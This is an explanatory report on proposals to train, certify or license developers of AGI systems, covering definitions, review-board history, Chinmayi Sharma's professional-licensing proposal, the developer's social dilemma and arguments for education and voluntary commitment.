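# Education and Certification Requirements for Developers of AGI Systems

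## What training, certifying and licensing a developer mean

Education and certification requirements for developers of artificial general intelligence (AGI) are proposed rules that would require people to train in safety and ethics, and perhaps pass an examination or obtain a licence, before building such systems. Advocates usually have in mind medicine or civil engineering, where a mistake can kill members of the public and a state or professional body decides who is fit to practise. Most published proposals cover AI engineers in general, including people who write hiring software, and only a few concern AGI, so it matters whom each proposal would bind and what it would require.

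### AGI and the people who build it

AGI usually means AI that performs at or above human level across most intellectual tasks, unlike a program that only plays chess. The definition in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015), a survey of ideas for keeping such systems from doing grave harm, requires competence in novel domains as well as familiar ones. *Requirements for Global Governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (Millennium Project, 2024), which reports a poll of an international panel, uses a stricter definition in which an AGI can also edit its own code and act autonomously.

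There is no agreed test for whether a system is AGI. In a 2012 paper that Sotala and Yampolskiy discuss, Ben Goertzel and Joel Pitt argued that no clear line divides narrow AI from AGI and that attempts to draw one had failed. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) found little consensus on whether AGI would ever arrive, let alone when. Today people can reasonably disagree about whether the strongest models already qualify.

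This makes rules hard to draft, since a statute about "AGI developers" would first have to settle who they are. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), a survey of expert opinion, calls an organisation an AGI lab if it has the stated goal of building AGI. That definition works for a survey, but a company could escape a law based on it by rewriting its mission statement. Legislators have preferred criteria they can measure. Their rules cover frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, and identify these companies by computing power, revenue or both. The two groups overlap a good deal, though a small lab that aims to build AGI but has little computing power is an AGI lab and not a frontier developer.

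Building a model at a frontier developer involves quite different jobs. Pretraining staff choose the data and the network design and run the first, enormous training job, in which the model learns to predict text and other material. Post-training staff make the raw model usable by training it further on worked examples and rewarding the answers they want. Much of the model's manner, refusals and skill at long tasks comes from this stage. Evaluation staff test what the model can do, including dangerous things, and how it behaves under pressure. Security staff guard the company's network and especially the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone who copied them could run it. Infrastructure engineers keep very large numbers of chips working together and write the software the other teams depend on. Managers, who may not have written code in years, decide how long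 testing lasts and whether to release the model.

A training or licensing rule has to specify which jobs it covers. A rule for "people who train the model" would cover the pretraining team, but it might well miss the security engineer who leaves the weights exposed and the executive who cuts testing short. Either of them could do as much harm as a careless researcher. Published proposals tend to refer to "AI developers" or "AI engineers" without specifying which jobs those terms include.

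### Certificate, certification, licence, accreditation

People use these words loosely, and a good deal of the disagreement about AGI developers goes away once the terms are straight.

A certificate shows that someone completed a course, such as a day of first-aid training. Certification is a stronger credential, in which a non-government body states that a person has passed its test of competence, as fitness organisations do for personal trainers. Gyms may prefer certified trainers, but anyone can legally take on clients without certification. Certification is voluntary unless an employer or a statute requires it.

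A licence is legal permission to do a kind of work, and doing that work without one is an offence. City bus drivers need one, for example. *Prioritizing Policies for Furthering Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the United States* (Hadley, 2022) reports that almost one in four American jobs requires a licence, including those of estate agents and radiologic technicians. State legislatures usually make these rules, and a person who practises in several states may need a licence from each. Certifying bodies and licensing boards can both punish members who fall below the standard, but only losing a licence bars a person from the work.

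Accreditation is approval of a school, course or certifying body. An agency that accredits a university vouches for its teaching, not for individual graduates. Licensed professions normally depend on accreditation because a licensing board that requires a suitable degree needs someone to decide which degrees qualify.

The AI literature uses "certification" more often for products than for people. Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues (2021), in *AI Certification*, define it as an attestation that "a product, process, person, or organization meets specified criteria". Only two of the seven AI programmes and proposals they examined dealt with individuals. One was a two-day executive course at Queen's University in Canada. The other was Elements of AI, a Finnish civics course for the general public, which more than 500,000 people had joined. It rewards anyone who finishes 90% of the exercises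 and gets at least half marks on the questions attempted. In the terms above, both courses award a certificate. Neither tests whether a person can build anything safely, though the Finnish course doesn't claim to. Of the four types of programme compared, the one for individuals got the worst ratings, partly because knowledge of AI methods goes out of date so quickly. That judgement is based on two short courses, and it would be a stretch to apply it to a demanding professional examination with regular renewal. A year later, Hadley cited ethical AI certifications from the companies CertNexus and Udemy, and described them as short and apparently little used.

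### Rules on persons and rules on everything else

Governments can license people, companies, models or users, and "AI licensing" has referred to each of these in different proposals.

The campaign group ControlAI wants a regulator with a three-tier licensing system, in which a developer would need a training licence before training any model above 10^25 FLOP, a measure of the total arithmetic used in training. The company would hold the licence and could hire any engineer to work on the model. The Millennium Project's scheme would license the system instead. A developer would prove that its AGI was safe and aligned with recognised values, a national government would license it, and a United Nations agency would certify the government's procedures. The scheme's closest provision to licensing individuals is a recommendation that governments verify security arrangements, including "personnel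 vetting", but vetting normally checks whether someone is a security risk, not whether they are competent. The panel's support even for licensing systems was limited, with only 39% of respondents rating national licensing procedures 9 or 10 out of 10, compared with 70% for the ability to switch off an AGI that breaks its operating rules.

Some writers have also proposed an "AI driver's licence", which people would earn through a short course before using powerful models. It would apply to users, not developers, so it is outside the scope of this report.

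There is a particular reason to examine people and projects early in the case of AGI. Cihon and colleagues point out that a system at or above human level in many domains might not be worth certifying, because humans could be powerless to make the corrections the certifier called for. Any certification would have to take place during development, while people are still in command. They also advise certifiers of AI in general to favour criteria that will last as the technology changes, such as ethics training for AI developers. This is not enough to justify personal licences, since a government could also act early by inspecting companies. But a purely product-based scheme, in which an inspector approves the finished system, may come too late for AGI.

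### Where the idea came from

Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, made an early, related proposal in Wired (2000). He argued that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics had become so dangerous that humanity should give up certain lines of research. Verifying that everyone had done so would require scientists and engineers to adopt a code of conduct "resembling the Hippocratic oath" and to blow the whistle when necessary, even if it did them serious personal harm. Joy's oath was a promise not to do certain work and had little to do with learning to build a dangerous thing well, but his proposal, like later ones, rests on the belief that a good deal depends on the conscience of the individual engineer.

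In the following decade, the people who worried about AGI thought mainly about projects. *Designing an Artificial Intelligence Research Review Committee* (Jordan, 2019) traces calls for some kind of review board to the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2003 and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2008. The model was the institutional review board, a committee that must approve a study on human subjects before it begins. A researcher submits a protocol, and the committee weighs the risks to subjects against the expected benefits. American rules require at least five members from varied backgrounds, including one with no ties to the institution.

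Sotala and Yampolskiy collected the main versions of this idea for AGI. In *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yampolskiy and Fox (2014) proposed that boards review research proposals and restrict those related to AGI. The restrictions would range from supervision and funding limits to a complete ban, and safety research would be encouraged. The American judge Richard Posner suggested a law requiring a federal catastrophic risks assessment board to review projects in dangerous fields and forbid any that put human survival at undue risk. Grant Wilson went furthest by proposing an international treaty. If a body of experts agreed that AGI or another line of research raised a "reasonable level of concern", states would have to regulate the research or temporarily prohibit it. The treaty would also set up ethical oversight organisations for researchers and mechanisms to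 monitor abuses of dangerous technology and oversee scientific publications.

Of the survey's review-board proposals, these oversight organisations come closest to regulating individual developers, but Sotala and Yampolskiy mention no entry requirement even there. Such boards judge whether a project should go ahead and largely do not assess the researcher. The survey also cites people who wanted no such boards. The legal scholar John McGinnis thought the government should fund safe AGI research instead of trying to regulate development, and Goertzel and Pitt preferred open-source development to regulation.

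Sotala and Yampolskiy warn in their survey that regulation may fail if developers follow only the letter of the law while privately regarding the rules as a nuisance and fears about AGI as overblown. Convincing governments might not be enough, they write, and the much larger group of people working in the field may need convincing too. This is the main argument for educating developers. But when discussing whether machines could learn human values, they also observe that society has no reliable method for instilling chosen values even in humans, despite a long history of trying. They don't apply this to AGI developers, but it is a reason to doubt that an ethics course will change what engineers do.

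No founding text for the training or certification of AGI developers stands out. The nearest thing in the early literature is a single sentence in Yampolskiy and Fox. They discuss confining an AGI and letting people ask it only "safe questions", which have a fixed set of possible answers that a human could check unaided. A group of experts could review each question beforehand, and these experts "should be trained AI safety engineers", familiar with the AI's design, its confinement and current work on machine ethics. This explicit training requirement covers the reviewers but not the people who built the system.

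Jordan took up the neglected question of design and recommended a committee modelled on those that oversee laboratory biosafety, with some features of the human and animal research boards. Her history of medical research also shows that systems for reviewing projects and for qualifying people can develop side by side. Alongside the review boards, some organisations now accredit an institution's whole programme for protecting research subjects, and others, such as the Association of Clinical Research Professionals, educate and certify the staff who carry out the studies. A system for AGI could adopt either project review or staff certification without the other.

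The calls to license individual developers came from people concerned with the ethics of AI already in use. In 2019 the ethicist Brent Mittelstadt, whom Hadley quotes, called it "a regulatory oddity" that societies license professions that serve the public but not the profession that builds machines to augment or replace those professions. He was referring to developers of high-risk or public-sector tools, such as facial recognition for the police. Hadley compared nine policies, including licensing or certifying AI developers, and thought that this one had poor prospects. The law professor Chinmayi Sharma has since argued for making AI engineering a licensed profession.

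Writers most concerned about AGI have mostly wanted to license or review systems, companies and projects, while those who wanted to license engineers have mostly been thinking about ordinary AI products. Supporters of licensing individual AGI developers still have to show that a remedy proposed mostly for ordinary products suits the dangers of AGI.

As of December 2026, no jurisdiction appears to require anyone to hold a licence or pass an examination before training a frontier model. The laws aimed at frontier developers place duties on the company. The European Union's AI Act, as passed in 2024, required companies to see to the "AI literacy" of their staff, but this requirement does not give anyone a qualification.

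There are roughly four positions on what to do next. Supporters of individual licensing want everyone in a covered role to pass an examination and answer to a board that can take the licence away. Others prefer education and persuasion, because they think developers who understand the risks and care about them will behave better than those who merely comply. A third group would regulate companies and their models, because companies decide what to build and have the money to pay if something goes wrong. A fourth would license nobody, either because they see no settled body of knowledge to test or because they expect licences to keep out competitors and do little for safety.

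## The case for a licensed profession

Chinmayi Sharma of Fordham University makes the most developed argument for licensing individual developers in *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025), a Washington University Law Review article that expands on her short essay *Setting a Higher Bar* (2023). She wants AI engineers to take accredited degrees and hold a licence. Professional bodies would write technical and ethical standards, injured people could sue engineers for malpractice, and tribunals could revoke licences. Her proposal is aimed at everyone who builds commercial AI, and she mentions AGI only in passing. Most of it would also apply to AGI developers, but one of her exemptions would leave out much of the work that most concerns people worried about AGI.

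### Why license the engineer

Sharma starts with the Covid-19 pandemic, when developers built hundreds of AI tools within months to diagnose patients or predict how ill they would become. One review she cites covered 731 of these tools and found five that performed adequately in studies at low risk of bias. Another examined 62 and found none fit for clinical use. The developers had used bad data and made basic errors in training and testing, and hospitals were already using some of the tools on patients.

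She thinks this is typical. Building a model involves many choices about data, network design, labels and tests, and an engineer can get each of them wrong in two ways. A technical mistake makes the system inaccurate. For example, a house-price model trained on data from Seattle will fail in Oaxaca. An ethical mistake makes the system illegitimate even if it works, as when someone trains a chatbot on a forum full of bigots. Some choices have no right answer. COMPAS, a program that American courts used to predict reoffending, gave risk scores that meant the same thing for black and white defendants. Yet among people who did not reoffend, black defendants were more than twice as likely to have received a higher score. Researchers showed that no design could be even-handed in both respects, so someone had to choose between them, and at present engineers make that choice.

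Once the model is finished, these choices are very hard to undo. Retraining seldom removes an unwanted behavior completely, and users find ways around guardrails that a company adds at the end. An inspector who examines only the product therefore arrives late, a problem Cihon and colleagues also feared for AGI. Sharma adds that regulators can't match industry salaries and that the technology changes faster than they write rules. Lawsuits are difficult too, because victims may never learn that AI harmed them, courts require a concrete injury, and it is hard to prove what went wrong inside an opaque system.

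She also objects to licensing companies or models on economic grounds. Talent would concentrate at big firms because small ones couldn't afford the lawyers. With a personal licence, an engineer could leave, start a company and show the licence to investors. This is a decent argument for makers of hiring software, but a much weaker one for frontier models, because the engineer would leave without the computing power needed to build them.

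One objection to licensing engineers is that managers decide what a company builds. Sharma replies that a hospital's board sets the budget, but it cannot order cuts that would force doctors to commit malpractice. Engineers who answered to a profession could likewise tell a manager that the testing schedule was too short. This reply holds only if the engineers' refusal to go along would stop the work.

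### The developer who refuses

*The social dilemma in artificial intelligence development and why we have to solve it* (Strümke, Slavkovik and Madai, 2021) took up that problem four years before Sharma's article. It describes a company building a tool to guide hiring. The developers notice that the tool discriminates against minorities and that fixing this would make it perform worse. They tell management, which dismisses the concern and perhaps threatens to replace them. The example condenses many conversations the authors have had at conferences with developers who wanted to know whether to risk their jobs.

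They call this a social dilemma, in which society would do best if everyone behaved in a certain way, but each individual would have to give up so much that people don't do it. The company wants to make a profit and survive. The developer wants first to keep the job and second, as a member of society, to see AI built ethically. A developer who refuses to do unethical work gives up the job, and if somebody else finishes the work, the AI is still built unethically.

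An invented example makes the structure plain. Suppose that refusing costs the developer 10, in lost pay and trouble, and that the harm from the system weighs 100 on the same scale. Let r be the chance that the company finds a replacement who does the work anyway. Refusal prevents the harm only if no replacement turns up, so its expected benefit is (1 − r) × 100. Refusing pays when

(1 − r) × 100 > 10,

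that is, when r is below 0.9. If r is 0.95, the expected benefit is 5, and the developer who refuses loses 10 to gain 5. If r is 0.5, the expected benefit is 50 and refusing is clearly worth it. The developer is just as conscientious in both cases, and the only difference is what other engineers would do.

Strümke and colleagues propose to lower r by making AI development a single licensed profession, modelled on medicine. Anyone who might replace a developer would then be bound by the same code and would risk losing their licence by breaking it. National organisations would keep registers of developers and revise the code as the technology changed. Strümke and colleagues also think that following the code could replace individual training in ethical method, as they believe it does in medicine. This is a surprising view for supporters of a profession, and Sharma, who wants compulsory ethics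 teaching, would disagree.

A voluntary code could achieve very little against a large employer, even if it won over most engineers. Using the same invented figures, suppose the company can ask ten other engineers, each of whom would take the job with probability 0.2. The chance that at least one says yes is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 0.89, so refusing is barely worthwhile. If the company can ask thirty, the chance is above 0.99 and refusing is futile again, although four in five engineers would say no. The code would have to cut each engineer's probability of accepting to 0.05 for the chance with thirty engineers to fall to about 0.79, which is low enough for refusing to make sense. This weakness of voluntary codes seems to be the best reason for making the code compulsory.

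Compulsion also works through punishment. Suppose a developer who loses their licence loses 200, and a board catches one in ten of those who go along with unsafe work. The expected loss from going along is then 20, compared with 10 from refusing, so the developer should refuse even if they are certain to be replaced. But much of what happens inside frontier AI companies is secret, and if the board heard about only one case in a hundred, the expected loss from going along would be only 2.

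For AGI, r has to include other companies. If a rival builds the same dangerous system, the harm occurs whether or not the first company found a replacement. Strümke and colleagues observe that companies also face a social dilemma, because a firm that slows down for ethical reasons may lose to one that doesn't. They propose solving the problem at the level of individual developers, since a company that cannot hire anyone for unethical work cannot do it. This works only where the licence applies. A developer in a country without one could undo the arrangement, and so could an AI system that does the refuser's job.

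The logic is sound, but nobody has measured r, and their paper has no data on whether licences make refusal more common. They offer the conference conversations, the analogy with medicine and the case of Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher whom Google forced out in 2020. They admit that professional codes may matter less than they believe.

### How the profession would work

Strümke and colleagues say little about the institutions, which Sharma describes in the last part of her article, beginning with education. Many leading universities now offer AI degrees with similar courses, so a common curriculum is already forming, but she finds that very few require any study of safety, security or ethics. She would make those subjects compulsory at accredited universities.

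Sharma wants a federal licence instead of fifty state ones, because AI systems cross state lines and the federal government already licenses pilots and nuclear reactor operators. Congress would create a licensing board and set its membership, which would include engineers and members of the public. The board would decide nearly everything else, including whether applicants need a particular degree, an examination or some years of experience, and whether the licence expires.

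The board would also define the profession. Sharma is sure that training a model counts as AI engineering and thinks that configuring one probably does, but she leaves open whether collecting the data or testing the result does. She would rather let the board decide, and revise its decision later, than write a definition into a statute. The boundaries of medical practice have changed similarly, with nurse practitioners now allowed to do work that only physicians used to do.

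Sharma distinguishes practising AI engineering from studying it. Under her proposal, people in research labs and open-source communities would need no licence because they are not building for the public, just as a physician studying new treatments in a laboratory is not treating patients. This exemption is sensible for ordinary products but leaves a serious gap for AGI. A frontier developer can train a very capable model and use it internally for months before selling anything, and in that time somebody could steal it, misuse it or lose control of it. Most of the pretraining team could plausibly say they were doing research. Sharma allows that research may need other rules, but a licence meant for AGI developers would have to start with training, even if the company calls it research.

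The professional bodies would write standards much more detailed than today's codes of ethics. Sharma's model for these standards is the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual*, the handbook of American psychiatry. Thousands of experts spent six years on it, reviewing the literature, testing draft standards in the field and taking public comment. She finds the existing AI standards and the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main American computing society, meager by comparison.

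Hundreds of people may work on one model, and each can say that the fault lay elsewhere. To address this, Sharma draws on the 1981 walkway collapse at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, which killed 114 people. An engineer had verbally approved an unsafe design change to a part he was not managing, assuming that the engineer in charge of it would catch any mistake. He later argued that each engineer was responsible only for his own part. The conduct committee of the American Society of Civil Engineers disagreed, holding that the engineer whose seal approves the final design is responsible for all of it. Under the same rule in AI, the person who gives final approval would be responsible for everything from the choice of data to red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses).

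This might work better for AGI than Sharma claims. A company that needs a licensed signature before it trains or releases a model has far fewer replacements for a signatory who refuses, so r is lower where a refusal matters most. But the signatory would be vouching for something that nobody fully understands, whereas a structural engineer can at least check the load on a rod. Mittelstadt (2019) observes in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* that there may be no single person who understands the design of a whole system or can predict its behaviour, and that people can rarely trace a problem back to one team member.

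Tribunals would enforce the standards. A colleague or a member of the public could report an engineer who, for example, had failed to check training data for private information. The board would investigate, hold a hearing if the case warranted one, and allow an appeal. It could fine or censure the engineer, order retraining, restrict the engineer to certain kinds of work, or suspend or revoke the licence. The complainant would not need to show the kind of injury that a court requires.

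Injured people could also sue, even if they had never dealt with the engineer, and the engineer could not escape the duty of care by contract. Sharma expects employers to pay for malpractice insurance, as hospitals do, which would give them a financial reason not to push staff into careless work. If the standards required engineers to record their decisions, as doctors record consultations, victims could more easily show what went wrong.

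Insurance suits harms of limited size, such as a misdiagnosis. No policy could cover the disasters that people fear from AGI, and the prospect of a lawsuit afterwards would mean little to anyone. So regulating AGI depends mostly on the tribunals, which can punish bad practice before it hurts anybody.

### Licensing only the riskiest work

Mittelstadt reached the idea of licensing by a different argument. He cites a 2019 survey by Jobin, Ienca and Vayena that found at least 84 initiatives had published ethical principles for AI, and a separate review that found many had settled on principles close to those of medical ethics. In medicine, he argues, such principles have some force because doctors share an aim, the patient's health, and have a long professional history, tested ways of turning principles into practice, and legal accountability. AI developers have none of these. The computing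 societies can expel a member who breaks their codes, but that person can go on working as before.

Licensing is one of his five recommendations, but he gives it a single paragraph and says only that it "may be necessary" to make AI development a formal profession. Because developers vary so much, he would start with those who build high-risk or public-sector systems. Strümke and colleagues would similarly require a licence only for developers of medium- and high-risk systems, using the risk categories in the European Union's draft AI law.

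Defining who needs a licence is notoriously difficult, and narrowing the licence makes it easier. Strümke and colleagues quote the legal scholar Urs Gasser and a co-author, who call the lack of agreed meanings for "AI", "profession" and "professional ethics" a "perfect definitional storm". But Mittelstadt's examples and the European categories mostly sort systems by use, and a general-purpose model has no single use when its developers train it. The same model may later help a child with fractions and a police force with surveillance. For AGI it would make more sense to license covered roles at frontier developers, which the law already identifies. That group is much smaller than "AI engineers", and its members can easily tell that they belong to it.

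Mittelstadt himself thought stronger professional accountability was unlikely in the near term, and noted that earlier proposals to license computing professionals had seen little uptake. He went on to argue that AI ethics must also address companies.

### Whether there is a standard to enforce

All of this assumes that a tribunal or court can tell good work from bad. The test is the standard of care, the level of skill the law expects. In an ordinary negligence case, a jury asks what a reasonable person would have done, and it may decide that a whole industry's custom is careless. Doctors and lawyers face a different test, as the law professor Bryan Choi explained in Communications of the ACM in 2021. The jury asks only whether the defendant followed practices that peers accept, and it may not substitute its own opinion.

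Tobey reports in *Software Malpractice in the Age of AI* (2018) that American courts have hardly ever applied this professional test to software. Part of the reason is circular. In 1992 a federal court in New Jersey held that clients trust professionals because licensing rules and professional codes require higher standards of them, and computer consultants had neither. Sharma concludes that the licence must come first and malpractice law will follow.

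*Software as a Profession* (Choi, 2020) proposes that the law treat software developers as professionals, at least for conventional software, before they have the customs of a profession, to give them an incentive to develop those customs. Sharma argues that this is too weak because a new test in court would change development little without licensing bodies and a change of culture.

In *AI Malpractice*, Choi (2024) observes that many scholars want AI builders to owe the public special duties, but there is little agreement on what those duties are and no legal framework for resolving the conflicts. For now, he recommends strict liability, under which a defendant pays for the harm even if nobody was careless. He gives particular weight to AI being an "interloper" that society has not yet absorbed. Later, he thinks, courts should apply the malpractice test where experts still disagree and have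 to use judgement, and the ordinary test of reasonable care where they have come to agree. The law professor Rebecca Crootof, who reviewed the article for Jotwell, also prefers strict liability in the near term.

Sharma reads Choi as sceptical of a profession because the field is young and lacks consensus, and argues that these are reasons to create one. She also argues that the field already has some standards. Developers know how to test a dataset for bias and how to red-team a model, but some people build models without the basic statistics needed to build them properly. A profession could begin by forbidding the worst practices and refine its rules later. Engineers would not have to agree on everything, because the professional test protects a minority view that has responsible support in the field.

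Choi and Sharma disagree less than they seem to. Choi thinks malpractice law is best suited to questions on which experts disagree, so expert disagreement can't be his main reason for not applying it to AI. Choi would make someone pay for the harm while standards develop, whereas Sharma would set up institutions to develop the standards faster, and a legislature could do both.

Her best evidence is the history of medicine. In the middle of the nineteenth century, perhaps half of Harvard's medical students could not write, and trained surgeons who dropped an instrument would pick it up and carry on. Malpractice suits multiplied. Doctors then campaigned for licences, lengthened the courses and introduced hard entrance examinations, and the standard of care rose. So a profession need not wait for a mature science. But bacteriology was entering the curriculum in the same period and would have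 improved care without licensing, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from licensing.

The comparison is even weaker for AGI. Medicine improved its standards by treating many patients and learning from those who died, but AGI developers may not get many attempts. No board today could examine a candidate on how to keep control of a system more capable than its makers, because nobody has shown how to do it. A board could enforce minimum standards that require developers to test systems before release, record the results, protect the weights and report dangerous findings. These standards are worth enforcing, but they fall well short of ensuring that AGI is safe.

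### Keeping the profession from serving itself

A test based on professional custom protects lax engineers if the whole profession is lax. Sharma presents the professional standard as protection for diligent engineers, which it is, but it would also protect anyone no worse than average. The profession therefore has to keep its standards high, and professions have many reasons not to.

Sharma accepts much of this criticism and concedes that some American licences look absurd, with cosmetologists needing on average ten times as many days of training as emergency medical technicians. But she argues that even harsh critics accept licences where customers cannot judge the quality of a service and mistakes hurt other people, and that AI fits this description.

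Sharma expects several problems, including falling standards and weak enforcement. Standards in American medicine fell when doctors let state legislatures write practice guidelines into law, because the guidelines went out of date and patients could no longer challenge them as inadequate. She wants Congress to refuse to do the same for AI and to keep insurers from pressing engineers to cut corners. Enforcement in medicine is weak because medical boards are short of money and staff. Sharma therefore wants a well-funded board that works in public and has lay members who care about enforcement. She would give the power to enforce standards to a separate agency such as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), much as the Securities and Exchange Commission enforces accounting standards.

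The last is the cartel problem, in which members of a profession limit entry so that they can charge more. When practitioners hold most of the seats on a licensing board, they can write rules that keep rivals out. Sharma would give non-practising members as many seats as practising ones. She relies on a 2015 Supreme Court decision about North Carolina's dental board, which opened the way for FTC antitrust cases against licensing boards.

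These are sensible precautions, but they fit poorly with the rest of her argument. She gives direct regulation only a supporting role, largely because government agencies are slow, lack expertise and give in to industry. Yet her safeguards depend on an expert, well-funded and independent government agency to supervise the engineers. If Washington can create such an agency, direct regulation of the companies could do more than she expects.

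A licensing board for frontier developers would also be hard to staff. Sharma complains that a few rich companies have monopolized AI expertise. To understand frontier training, the board would have to recruit from those companies or from people who had recently left them. Reserving half the seats for outsiders would not help much if only the insiders could follow the evidence.

### Reception

The proposal attracted attention well before the law review published it. Justin Hendrix, the editor of Tech Policy Press, recorded a podcast about it, *A Hippocratic Oath for AI* (2024). David Evan Harris, a former research manager at Meta, mentioned it in his testimony at a Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing, where former technology employees described the industry's failure to regulate itself. As of December 2026, no senator appears to have introduced a bill based on it.

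"Some people love the paper, some people hate it," Sharma told the writer Jim McDermott in an interview for Fordham, adding that she had meant to provoke. Most of what is known about engineers' views comes from her own account of the feedback. People often tell her that technology workers are too libertarian ever to accept a licence. She answers that doctors also lobbied against licensing until patients began suing them in large numbers, and then lobbied for it. She likewise expects the public to turn against AI after "some bad stuff happens", lawsuits to follow, and engineers to want the protection of a profession.

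That may be a good prediction, but it is a worrying plan for AGI, where the harm could be severe. Strümke and colleagues argue that the profession should be established before a crisis occurs.

Critics also told Sharma that licensing would discourage innovation. She replied that innovation means discovery, not selling things, so research could stay unrestricted while fewer products reached the market. She was content to lose some products that make false claims. Her answer depends on the same research exemption that would let an AGI project grow without a licence.

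Later legal work has paid more attention to the people who build AI, but has not moved towards licensing them. Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, criticises most approaches to AI safety for looking at the systems and ignoring the workers who design, test and maintain them. The title of his 2025 conference paper, *Towards Computational Foreseeability*, refers to a basic question in negligence law, whether the defendant could have foreseen the harm. *Digital Malpractice*, by Gilad Mills of Harvard, applies professional negligence to digital platforms. It draws on "public callings", an old common-law category under which courts held businesses in important service trades liable for incompetent work. On that approach the company owes the professional duty, and its engineers need no licence.

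## The case for education and voluntary commitment

Licensing boards make engineers work carefully by threatening to end their careers, but advocates of education and persuasion think it matters more whether engineers want to work carefully. Seth Baum's *On the promotion of safe and socially beneficial artificial intelligence* (2017) makes this argument most fully. Baum, who studies global catastrophic risks, considers superintelligence as well as existing AI, so his argument applies to AGI more directly than Sharma's does.

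### How rules can backfire

Baum distinguishes two ways of getting developers to build safe and beneficial AI. Extrinsic measures are constraints or incentives from outside the field, such as a law against a certain design or a grant for a better one. They are based on the assumption that developers would otherwise choose badly, so somebody has to check on them and punish those who disobey. Intrinsic measures make developers want to build beneficial AI.

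Developers also react to the rules themselves, and Baum thinks this reaction can decide whether a rule works. Laws requiring dog owners to clean up after their dogs mostly succeed, although the authorities rarely enforce them. But some people believe a constitutional ban on flag burning would lead Americans to burn more flags, because the ban would turn the act into a protest against censorship.

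These examples give Baum's argument little support. The dog law is a success for regulation, so supporters of licensing could cite it. The flag example is a guess about an amendment the United States has never adopted. Baum had to borrow from other fields because there was little research on how to promote beneficial AI.

A hypothetical example shows how much resentment it would take for a rule to do net harm. Suppose that 60 of 100 developers already work carefully, and that a new rule frightens 20 of the other 40 into doing the same. If five of the original 60 resent the rule so much that they start doing the bare minimum, 75 developers are still careful, 15 more than before. The rule does net harm only if more than a third of the original 60 react this way. A bad enough rule could cause that, but nobody has measured the reaction among AI developers.

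Everitt and colleagues summarise Baum as holding that regulation may lead researchers to look for ways round it and that intrinsic measures are more likely to work. Baum's own abstract makes a weaker claim, that intrinsic measures are "at least as important" and that intrinsic factors can determine whether extrinsic measures succeed. This claim is easier to believe and fits Sotala and Yampolskiy's warning about developers who see rules as a nuisance. It is also compatible with a licence, provided that engineers think the licence is reasonable.

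A compulsory safety course combines extrinsic and intrinsic approaches. Engineers are required to take it, but it is meant to change what they want. If they regard it as an afternoon of clicking through slides, it probably won't constrain their behavior or change their motives.

### Changing what developers want

Most of Baum's methods are familiar from other campaigns. The first is to change social norms, so that a researcher who neglects safety feels out of step with colleagues. Everitt and colleagues mention enlarging the groups of AI researchers who openly promote safe AI and holding conferences on the subject as ways to do this. Baum adds that a community can stigmatize AI that is not beneficial, and that people listen more to messengers they respect. For a frontier developer, this last point suggests that a senior pretraining researcher would teach a safety course better than the legal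 department.

The second method is to recruit allies such as car manufacturers and armed forces, which want AI that works safely and can offer researchers money and interesting problems. This is sensible, though it works largely through incentives rather than by changing what researchers want. An ally's idea of safety may also be narrow. For example, an army wants weapons that don't hit its own side, which is different from wanting AGI to be safe for everybody.

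Baum's third suggestion concerns framing. Calling AGI development a race implies that somebody wins, so he wants people to stress that a hurried race is likely to end in a very unsafe AGI. He also recommends describing AI researchers as good people who sometimes do bad things, and assuring them that attention to safety does not threaten their jobs. That assurance is true of most safety work, but it would be false if safety required a company to stop training larger models.

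Baum's last method is public commitment. Researchers state publicly that they care about safe AI, and others remind them of it when they act otherwise. Acting against one's declared beliefs causes discomfort that psychologists call cognitive dissonance. Researchers can relieve it by coming to believe what they declared, but they can also relieve it by deciding that their work was safe all along.

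In a later paper, *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2018) argued that the dispute over whether to worry about present or future AI distracted from a more useful distinction, between researchers who develop AI because it is intellectually interesting and those who want to benefit society. He wanted norms to move people into the second group.

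### What researchers think of being governed

In *Global Catastrophic Risk and the Drivers of Scientist Attitudes Towards Policy*, Nathan and Hyams (2022) provide some interview evidence on how large that task is. They interviewed fifteen researchers and technologists, about half of whom worked on AI and the rest on biotechnology. Four-fifths were in the United States, and more than a third were at the top of their field.

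The most noticeable attitude was what Nathan and Hyams call the "engineering mindset", an overriding interest in how things work and in building them. One senior AI researcher wished he never had to think about policy, which he found "boring and distressing". Another interviewee said that computer scientists know someone will have to create institutions to control what they are building, but think "it's somebody else's job". A third thought that most people working to make AI more capable would oppose any governance of their research.

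This seems to support Baum, but much of it is second-hand. Interviewees tended to attribute the hostility to their colleagues, not themselves, and many discussed policy in lively detail. Nathan and Hyams suggest that scientists may care about policy more than they admit to each other, or that the few who do care may be the ones who agree to interviews. The difference matters for Baum's methods. If researchers are hiding their concern, public commitments could work quickly, because each signature would show the others that they are not alone. If most are indifferent, a campaign would have to build that concern almost from nothing.

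The interviewees were also more interested in the dangers of neighbouring fields than in those of their own. This is a good reason to educate developers in particular, since early developers can still change a technology's direction, and it may be too late to do so by the time outsiders see the danger.

But the interviews also contain evidence for extrinsic measures. A microbiologist said scientists respect the rules because those who ignore them don't get funding. A senior AI academic, pressed on what could make the technology safer, hesitated and then suggested regulating big tech. Most interviewees thought money explained a great deal. One described technical experts who took an interest in policy in Washington and then went back to research in California for the salary. Any norm of caution has to compete with salaries like that. Nathan and Hyams submitted their paper in January 2021,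 before ChatGPT made AI policy a public issue, so attitudes may have changed since.

### Teaching ethics from the start

*A 20-Year Community Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Research in the US* (Gil and Selman, 2019) reports the results of three workshops attended by people from universities and from companies such as Google and Microsoft. It recommends AI curricula from school to postgraduate level, each with a significant part on ethical issues, including safety, control, reliability, privacy and trust. It also recommends that teachers teach these subjects throughout computer science instead of leaving them to separate courses. The aim is "to instill ethical thinking in all AI professionals".

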